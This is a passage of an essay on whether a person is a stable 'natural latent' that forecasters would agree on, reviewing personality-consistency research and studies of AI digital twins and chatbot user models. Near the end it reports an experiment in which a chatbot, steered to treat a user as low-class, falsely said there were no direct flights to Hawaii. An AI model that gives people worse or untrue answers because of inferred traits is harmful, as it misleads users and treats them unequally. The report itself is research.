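In the second variation, Ruth has no trait. She makes her first 101 choices at random, as if by tossing a fair coin. She then sees that most of them happened to be careful and concludes that she is a careful person. From then on, this belief leads her to make the careful choice with probability 0.6. If most of her early choices had been restless, she would have concluded that she was a restless person and made the restless choice with probability 0.6.

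Her story meets both conditions. A forecaster can infer it with certainty from the first 101 choices, since it is what the majority of them were. He can also recover it from the next 101, with the same 0.08 bits of uncertainty as before. Her later choices depend on her earlier ones only through the story, so the story mediates exactly. It is a slightly better natural latent than the trait was, although it was false when she first told it, because she had mistaken a chance majority for a fact about her character.

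A forecaster who had the first record might notice a difference, because random choices produce an average majority of about 54 or 55 out of 101, while a Ruth with a real trait would produce about 61. But a forecaster who started watching after she adopted the story would see exactly what he would see if she had the trait, however long he watched. Dennett's paper has a similar pair of cases. He made his first pictures by printing sharp bars and adding noise, and later ones by scattering dots loosely around five lines and repeatedly applying a rule that sharpened the edges. He accepts that close inspection could show which process made a picture, but thinks it can still be reasonable to describe both kinds as bars.

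An experimenter could tell the two Ruths apart by convincing her that most of her early choices had been restless. A Ruth who was following a story about herself would become restless, while a Ruth with a trait would stay careful. Swedish researchers did something like this when they secretly reversed people's answers to political questions, and the opinions that had shifted a week later seem to fit the story better than the trait.

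So a person can be both a stable variable that every good forecaster would find and a story that a brain tells itself, though the two descriptions are often presented as rivals. On Velleman's account they would normally go together, because his narrator tends to do what it says it will do. But forecasters would have reason to agree on the story only if it affected behaviour. Sebo's Tim thinks of himself as a loving brother and goes on being cruel. If that belief has no effect on his behaviour, nobody could infer it from what he does.

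*Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* describes a squirgle, a strange object that a one-off piece of code generates on a television and that exists nowhere else. Viewers can still recognise the same squirgle later, predict that a shiny spot on it will still be there, and discover a scratch they had missed. The post argues that people can learn about their own values in much the same way. One commenter replied that the fictional thing is "you", a useful narrative that the brain makes up about itself to help it deal with other brains. In the example of Ruth's story, the post and the commenter could both be right.

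### When predictions only nearly agree

The theorem applies only if the two forecasters make the same predictions about the records. In Dennett's case, Brown and Jones disagree about whether Ella will kill herself, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. The theorem rules out a narrower possibility, in which two forecasters agree about everything Ruth might do but have incompatible accounts of who she is, even though one of those accounts is a natural latent.

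Two models can make nearly the same predictions using very different variables. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, an earlier post from the same research, gives an example. One forecaster is almost certain that a million-bit message arrives exactly as sent. The other is almost certain that it arrives as unrelated noise. Each allows a chance of roughly one in a quadrillion that the other is right. Their predictions are close by a standard measure, since someone who used the wrong forecaster's code to describe the data would need only about 50 extra bits in a description of at least a million. Yet the first forecaster's natural latent is the entire message, and the second's is empty.

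In Ruth's case, one forecaster could be convinced that she has the same character everywhere and the other that she has none, though a striking enough surprise could still change either one's mind. A commenter on the post objected that these forecasters live in very different worlds, and that two models trained on somewhat different data would not usually be so far apart. That is plausible, but it means the usual measure of closeness is the wrong one here. The post also describes a way of constructing the variables that limits the disagreement, but the limit weakens as the number of separate observations grows, and the post calls the limit mediocre.

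The definition used here requires the records to determine the variable, at least approximately. A looser version allows the variable some randomness of its own. The theory also leaves open whether an approximate variable of the stricter kind exists wherever one of the looser kind does. Wentworth and Lorell believed they had proved that it does, but they withdrew the proof in the online version of *Natural Latents* because of a fatal flaw.

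### Agreement that people put there

Wentworth and Lorell think that different minds converge on similar concepts. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must already have had most of the concept. Researchers looking inside neural networks find concepts that people recognise. Separate networks also develop similar internal representations, and engineers can sometimes merge them. Wentworth and Lorell offer two reasons for this convergence, as intuitions rather than theorems. A system that must predict with limited capacity will tend to keep the smallest variable that is enough for its predictions, and a natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates. A system that must work even when it loses some inputs will tend to track whatever it can recover from the rest, and a natural latent contains all such redundant information.

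The evidence for convergence is weaker for persons, because language models learn from text that people wrote, and that text already divides the world into named individuals with characters. If a language model has a variable for Ruth, it may have learned from us that there should be one. Babies don't provide independent evidence either, since they share their parents' kind of brain and grow up among people who treat them as persons. Mindshaping would also mean that the data contain persons partly because people believe in them.

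This weakens the argument from convergence without refuting it. If mindshaping has made Ruth consistent, her consistency is a fact about her, and even a forecaster that had never read human writing would need to account for it. A fair test would train a model only on records of what people do, such as their movements and purchases, with names and other identifiers removed, and then check whether it had formed one lasting variable for each human being. A variable that only tracked a body would be weak evidence, because a body can be in only one place at a time and representing each organism separately would help a model predict locations. To be evidence of a character as well as an organism, the variable would have to help predict choices of quite different kinds.

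Even then, a model might never represent the character separately. A very powerful forecaster could track Ruth's tiredness, her bank balance, the friend in the room and eventually her neurons. If her character were a natural latent and the forecaster's variables explained every connection between her records, her character could be computed from those variables. But the forecaster might never compute it, just as someone who tracked every molecule in a gas could predict its behaviour without calculating the temperature. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* describes the conditions as a tool for relating the internals of a neural network's model to those of a human's. People would still have to find which variable in the network, or which combination of variables, corresponded to her character.

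### A character is not a ranking

Even if every forecaster found the same Ruth, they would not necessarily have found a unified holder of her preferences, because a natural latent need not supply a consistent ranking of outcomes.

Suppose two kinds of people choose among the three boxes of Christmas ornaments. The first kind always prefers the red-ball box to the green-ball box, the green to the blue, and the blue to the red. The second kind always has the opposite preferences. A single choice reveals which kind of person someone is, and from that you can predict all her other choices perfectly. Her kind is therefore an exact natural latent between any two records of her choices, which is a better result than the careful Ruth ever achieved, even though her preferences are circular.

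The reverse is also possible. Ruth might have a complete and consistent ranking of every combination of job and dinner, in which her taste in jobs has no connection with her taste in food. Her choices at work would then not help predict her choices in restaurants, and no variable would be redundant across the two records. Forecasters who compared the records would not find Ruth, even though her preferences were perfectly unified.

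When Ruth says she is trying to find out what she really wants, she speaks as though there were already an answer. *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges the Is-Ought* treats whether there is one as a separate question, since people could model their values as something to discover even if there were nothing to find. A natural latent could provide part of an answer. If forecasters agreed that Ruth was restless, they would have found a fact that she could also discover, and be wrong about. That fact might still not settle whether she would rather resign, go part-time or stay.

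## How stable and predictable people are, in surveys and in AI simulations

In the worked example, a careful Ruth was assumed to make the careful choice 60% of the time. Psychologists have been measuring how consistent people are for about a century. In the 1920s Theodore Newcomb kept daily records of boys at a summer camp, such as how much of the time each boy talked at table or played alone. The boys' behaviour in one situation had an average correlation of only about 0.14 with their behaviour in another. Walter Mischel reviewed such research in 1968 and put the correlations for single behaviours at 0.1 to 0.3. If people came in two equally common kinds, like the careful and the restless Ruth, a correlation of 0.14 would mean that they acted in character about 69% of the time, and 0.3 would mean about 77%.

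In 1979 Seymour Epstein found that people look far more consistent when their behavior is averaged over several days. Their averages for a few days often correlated at around 0.9 with their averages for a different few days. A mood or a bad night's sleep affects one act, but such influences tend to cancel out over many acts. If single acts correlate at *r*, averages of *n* acts correlate at *nr*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), provided that every act reflects the trait equally well. With *r* at 0.2, averages of 10 acts correlate at 0.71, and averages of 36 acts correlate at 0.90. The same people can therefore show both the weak correlations Mischel reported and the strong ones Epstein found.

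Averaging over days does not show whether people behave the same way in different settings. According to *Temporal Stability and Cross Situational*, Mischel himself accepted by 1979 that behaviour is substantially stable over time, but thought it only slightly consistent across situations. Ruth would fit that description if she had different traits at work and at home.

People's descriptions of themselves also predict how they behave on average. In 15 studies, which gathered more than 20,000 reports, people filled in a personality questionnaire and then described their current behaviour several times a day. The questionnaires correlated with average reported behaviour at between 0.42 and 0.56. Vazire and Mehl found a correlation of only about 0.25 when they compared students' predictions of their own behaviour with sound recordings. The correlations in the 15 studies may be higher partly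 because the same person answered the questionnaire and reported the behaviour.

### Years and decades

To measure stability over longer periods, researchers test the same people twice and check whether they keep their places relative to one another. A change that everyone shares, such as becoming calmer at the same rate, doesn't affect the result. In 1984 James Conley found that the results of 60 such studies roughly fitted the formula *C* = *R* × *s*ⁿ, where *C* is the correlation after *n* years, *R* is the reliability of the questionnaire and *s* is the stability from one year to the next. With *R* at 0.9 and *s* at 0.98, which is close to Conley's estimate for personality, the correlation is 0.74 after ten years and 0.40 after forty.

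Personality also becomes more stable with age, at least until young adulthood. Brent Roberts and Wendy DelVecchio pooled 152 studies in 2000 and found that the correlation between trait scores taken about seven years apart rose from roughly 0.3 in childhood to more than 0.7 after the age of fifty. Wiebke Bleidorn and colleagues pooled 189 studies in 2022 but found that stability levelled off in young adulthood. Either way, an adult who is more careful than her brother will probably still be more careful than him ten years later.

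The preferences that economists measure are sometimes less stable than traits, depending on the method. In 2017 Renato Frey and colleagues gave 1,507 people 39 measures of risk-taking and retested 109 of them about six months later. People's descriptions of their willingness to take risks were fairly stable, but their choices in gambling tasks were much less so. A gambling task may include too few choices to give a stable score, which would make it more like one of Newcomb's single observations than one of Epstein's averages. But different tasks also identified different people as risk-takers, and making each task longer would not necessarily fix that.

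Preferences about time seem to be more stable. In 2009 Kris Kirby found that people's discount rates, the *k* that researchers measured in K.C., correlated at about 0.7 with their rates a year earlier. So a person's patience may be about as stable as her conscientiousness, while her choice between two gambles is less useful for predicting her next one.

### A factor that is in nobody

All these correlations compare people with one another. Psychologists identified the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) in much the same way, by looking for groups of answers that tend to go together across thousands of people. They treat each group as the sign of an underlying factor. But the comparison doesn't establish that Ruth has some amount of conscientiousness inside her that makes her punctual and tidy.

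Suppose Ruth, her brother and a colleague each get one score for tidiness at work and another for tidiness at home, every week for three weeks.

| | Week 1 (work, home) | Week 2 (work, home) | Week 3 (work, home) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 7, 9 | 8, 8 | 9, 7 |
| Her brother | 4, 6 | 5, 5 | 6, 4 |
| Her colleague | 1, 3 | 2, 2 | 3, 1 |

Suppose Ruth has 16 points of effort to divide between her desk and her kitchen each week, her brother has 10 and their colleague has 4. In any given week, whoever has the tidier desk also has the tidier kitchen, and the correlation across the three people is exactly 1. A statistician with one week's data would conclude that a single factor, tidiness, explains all the differences. But for each person over time the correlation is exactly −1, because a tidier desk always means a messier kitchen. The factor reflects a real difference between the three people,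 although nothing in Ruth changes from week to week that makes both places tidier at once.

Similar scores can also have different causes. Ruth may be tidy because she is afraid of losing an invoice, and someone else because his wife insists on it. Across many such people, a factor could predict behaviour well even if no single mechanism lay behind it. Godman (2024) presents this as a dilemma for the whole discipline in *Latent Variables, Psychological Constructs, and The Prospect of Scientific Kinds in Psychology*. Factors such as the Big Five do well if good scientific categories are those that predict, but badly if psychological categories are supposed to describe something in each person, because most of the evidence for them comes from comparing people. A forecaster who compares Ruth with thousands of others may therefore rely on a variable that someone who had studied only Ruth would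 never need.

### Simulating a particular person

A computer model that forecasts what Ruth will say could now be built. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. A language model then read each transcript and answered questions as that person. They compared its answers with the person's own, and asked each person the same questions again two weeks later to see how consistently people answer.

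The original 2024 study tested the simulations on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. According to *Identity from the Outside* (2026), they were 85% as accurate as people were at reproducing their own answers, while simulations given only demographic facts were about 70% as accurate. A revised version of the study uses a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and adds simulations that draw on survey answers as well as the interview. The table gives the revised version's raw scores. The first column shows the score from giving everybody the most common or average answer.

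| | Same answer for everybody | Demographics only | Interview and survey | The person, two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitudes: share of answers that match | 59.3% | 60.4% | 72.8% | 79.5% |
| Big Five traits: average error on a 1–5 scale | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Choices in games: average error on a 0–1 scale | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

Figures like 85% are less impressive than they sound, because guessing the most common answer to each question, with no information about the individual, already scores 75%. On attitude questions, that guess matches 59.3% of people's answers, while people match their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time. The best of these simulations covers about two-thirds of the range between those two figures, which is still a substantial result, since demographics alone cover almost none of it.

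The interviews contained the answer to about one survey question in ten and some basis for inferring it for about four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Discarding four-fifths of each transcript lowered the accuracy of the interview-only simulations only from 69.4% to 67.1%. A conventional statistical method, which used other participants' responses to estimate how answers go together, reached 72.6%, nearly the same as the best simulation. Much of the information needed to simulate Ruth may therefore be where she stands among other people, plus some common sense about lives like hers.

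The results were very different for the five games that participants played for real money, such as one in which a player decides how much of a sum to share with somebody else. No simulation predicted people's choices better than the average choice did, and the extra information didn't help. Fine-tuning a smaller model on other participants' choices lowered the error to 0.24, but the model achieved this by giving nearly everyone the same answer. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal how people understand themselves and what values they express, but not how these turn into behaviour when money or reputation is at stake. If so, the simulations had good information about how people describe themselves and much less about the preferences behind their choices.

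### Twins on new questions

Researchers and companies call such a simulation a digital twin. The most widely used public data for building them come from *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, 2025), a four-wave survey of 2,058 Americans. Its roughly 500 questions took an average of 2.4 hours and covered personality, thinking skills, economic choices and well-known experiments on biases. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) report in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* that the first twins had an accuracy of 71.7% on questions held back from them. This was 87.7% of people's own consistency, which implies that people matched their earlier answers with about 82% accuracy when they answered again.

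These first tests mostly used well-known questions, which might have been in a language model's training data. For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) therefore ran 19 new studies with 1,784 of the same people, covering 164 outcomes such as willingness to share a news article. They measured accuracy as one minus the average gap between the twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the scale's range. A twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 on a seven-point scale scores 0.833.

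| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, with random answers in place of a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All the answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Giving AI twins hundreds of a person's answers, rather than only demographic facts, improved their accuracy by an insignificant 0.002. It did more to raise the correlation, which measures whether the twins put people in the right order. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people of similar background who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins with only demographic facts might say 3 for both. Twins with every answer might say 3 and 5, which is just as far off but shows who feels less in control. Even so, a correlation of 0.197 leaves about 96% of the variation between people unexplained.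 The twins also varied less from one another than people do on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

Park's simulations may look so much better partly because, as Peng and colleagues point out, the 2024 study calculated its correlations across questions for each person, whereas theirs calculated them across people for each question. A twin that gave the typical person's answers would do quite well on the first measure, because people largely agree about many questions. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, calculated both for twins built from Toubia's data. The correlations across questions were medium to large, but the correlations across people were mostly below 0.30, and on about half of the tasks they were no better than chance.

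Accuracy probably also depends on how closely the questions a model has to answer relate to the information it is given. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) built twins of 500 people from a German household panel and tested them on 183 of its other questions. The best accuracy was 78.8%, and the best correlation across people was 0.59. Someone's answers about their job and family presumably help a lot in predicting their other answers on the same subjects. Predicting an opinion about hiring algorithms from a personality test is harder.

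Simulated answers can also match a group's average without matching the individuals in it. Wang and colleagues observe that randomly shuffling simulated answers among participants would not change the average or the apparent effect of an experiment, although the answers would no longer be informative about any individual. When they reconstructed 12 behavioural studies with digital twins, the twins could reproduce the average effects but gave little information about who differed from the average. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about models that infer Big Five scores from people's writing. The models' average error can be low because their estimates stay close to what is typical of the population, and only GPT-4, on some traits, did convincingly better than simply guessing typical scores.

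### Learning from experiments

Language models may predict people's choices poorly because they learn from text and not from watching people choose. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, tried to correct this by fine-tuning Meta's Llama model on more than 10 million choices made by 60,092 people in 160 psychological experiments. They held back the data from a tenth of the participants and tested whether the resulting model, Centaur, could predict those people's choices. Centaur typically assigned a probability of about 64% to the choice a participant made, compared with 56% for the original Llama and 57% for psychologists' specialised models. It beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

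Centaur was given a participant's earlier choices in the same experiment. General facts about the person seem to add very little. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, assembled a larger collection covering 208,021 people and gave various models each participant's age, gender, nationality, education, clinical diagnosis and questionnaire scores, where available. The benefit ranged from −0.02 to 0.02 standard deviations, which is effectively zero, even in experiments on development, where age is known to matter. But the models received a short profile, not a two-hour interview, so the result is stronger evidence about short profiles than about individuals.

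The same study also helps explain why twins choose too sensibly. The further training that turns a raw language model into a helpful assistant consistently made the models worse at predicting people, particularly in reasoning tasks. This training rewards correct answers, and people often give incorrect ones. In Zhang and Ma's tests, when offered a vaccine that carried some risk, people refused it about 45% of the time and the twins less than 10%. Irrelevant numbers barely influenced the twins' estimates of how many African countries there are, because the twins mostly gave the right answer, 54.

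Critics of Centaur say that predicting choices isn't the same as modelling a mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur describes behaviour without proposing any mechanism behind it, and would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity. Binz and colleagues had already run a related test in 2025, in which Centaur predicted people's strategies in economic games with 64% accuracy but those of an artificial agent with only 35%. This suggests that Centaur has learned something specific to people, but it doesn't answer the objection about mechanisms.

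### What a chatbot represents about its user

Researchers can also look inside a language model for a representation of the user. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) used 13,900 artificial conversations in which a language model played a user of a given age, gender, education or social class. The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on the open chatbot Llama-2-Chat-13B. The probes identified these characteristics with 94% to 98% accuracy. When the researchers shifted the model's internal activity towards a different kind of user, its answers changed to match. For example, the chatbot at first mentioned both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but claimed there were no direct flights once they had set the user's class to low.

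The probes' accuracy is weak evidence that the chatbot has a model of its user. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that a classifier that only counted short sequences of words and letters, with no language model, did about as well, scoring 98% for age and 92% for gender against the probes' 98% and 94%. The users' wording revealed their age and gender, so the probes could have been picking up style. The chatbot may still have a model of its user, and the Hawaii answer does suggest that something in its activity affects how it treats people. But pushing the chatbot towards a kind of user is different from finding out what it had inferred about the actual user.

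A later method starts from what a model concludes in real conversations. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked three open models multiple-choice questions about the user, covering 13 characteristics such as education and trust in AI. They then compressed each model's internal state into 128 numbers. They chose the compression so that a second copy of the model, without access to the conversation, would give the same answers when they added the numbers to its activity. The numbers therefore had to encode the model's beliefs about the user, whether or not they were true.

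Rewriting these numbers changed the models' beliefs about users. In Llama-3.1-8B, attempts to change the belief about one characteristic in a particular way succeeded 78% of the time, compared with 21% for a similar change to the raw activity and 13% for a random change. Beliefs about other characteristics also changed 37% of the time on average, so the model's beliefs about a user are partly linked. Changing a model's beliefs about a user's intentions could also change whether it refused a request.

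Holmov and colleagues also report that the three models arrange users in a similar way internally. This resembles the convergence that Wentworth and Lorell expect, though here too the models may have picked it up from human text. The similarity has been shown only for kinds of user, such as people with or without a degree, and not for what distinguishes Ruth from other cautious, middle-aged bookkeepers. A model could also contain a variable for Ruth's values because engineers deliberately trained it to. *VISTA* (2026), for example, infers a person's values from a few survey answers and turns them into an adjustment to the model's activity, which steers it towards that person's answers to other questions.

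### Traits, attitudes and choices

AI models predict personality traits fairly well. Given an interview and a survey, Park's simulations closed about half the gap between how well demographics predict a person's Big Five scores and how consistent that person's own answers are. Zhang and Ma's digital twins predicted such scores nearly as well from only the most relevant answers as from all of them, so a small part of what people say about themselves may contain most of the information. Traits also last for decades, so they are the best candidates for variables that different forecasters would share, although they don't amount to a ranking of outcomes.

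The simulations recover most of the attitudes people consistently express about politics, religion and family, but these surveys rarely ask about trade-offs. Ruth might want both lower taxes and better hospitals, and her answers would not show which she wants more. The simulated attitudes also follow a simpler pattern than the real ones. One underlying dimension accounts for 14% of the variation in attitudes among the real participants, compared with 24% in the best simulations and 43% in those that rely on demographics. These figures compare people with one another, so they don't prove that any one simulated person is more single-minded than her original, but they do suggest caution about a simulated Ruth whose views all fit together.

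If people rank outcomes, the ranking should show in their choices, but simulations predict a person's choices barely better than the average answer does. Simulations may even show a ranking that the person lacks. When a third option is added that is clearly worse than one of two others, people often shift towards the option it is worse than. They also tend to prefer whichever option is in the middle. Someone with a fixed ranking would not change her mind in these ways. Peng's twins showed neither effect, although people did, so the twins were closer than their originals to the consistent agents of economic theory. If a twin of Ruth ranked her options perfectly, it might only have learned how a sensible person would answer, not what Ruth prefers.

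It is also hard to tell from Ruth's own answers whether she has a ranking. Suppose she has a fixed ranking of the three boxes of ornaments but sometimes slips, so that she gives the same answer 80% of the time when asked again about the same pair. Park's participants were about that consistent on the survey. She would then name the box she ranks higher about 89% of the time, and her answers about the three pairs would form a circle 10% of the time. Someone with no ranking, who tossed a coin for each pair, would produce a circle 25% of the time. An observer could not tell the two apart from one round of questions, and would have to ask many times, in more than one setting, before concluding whether Ruth had a ranking.
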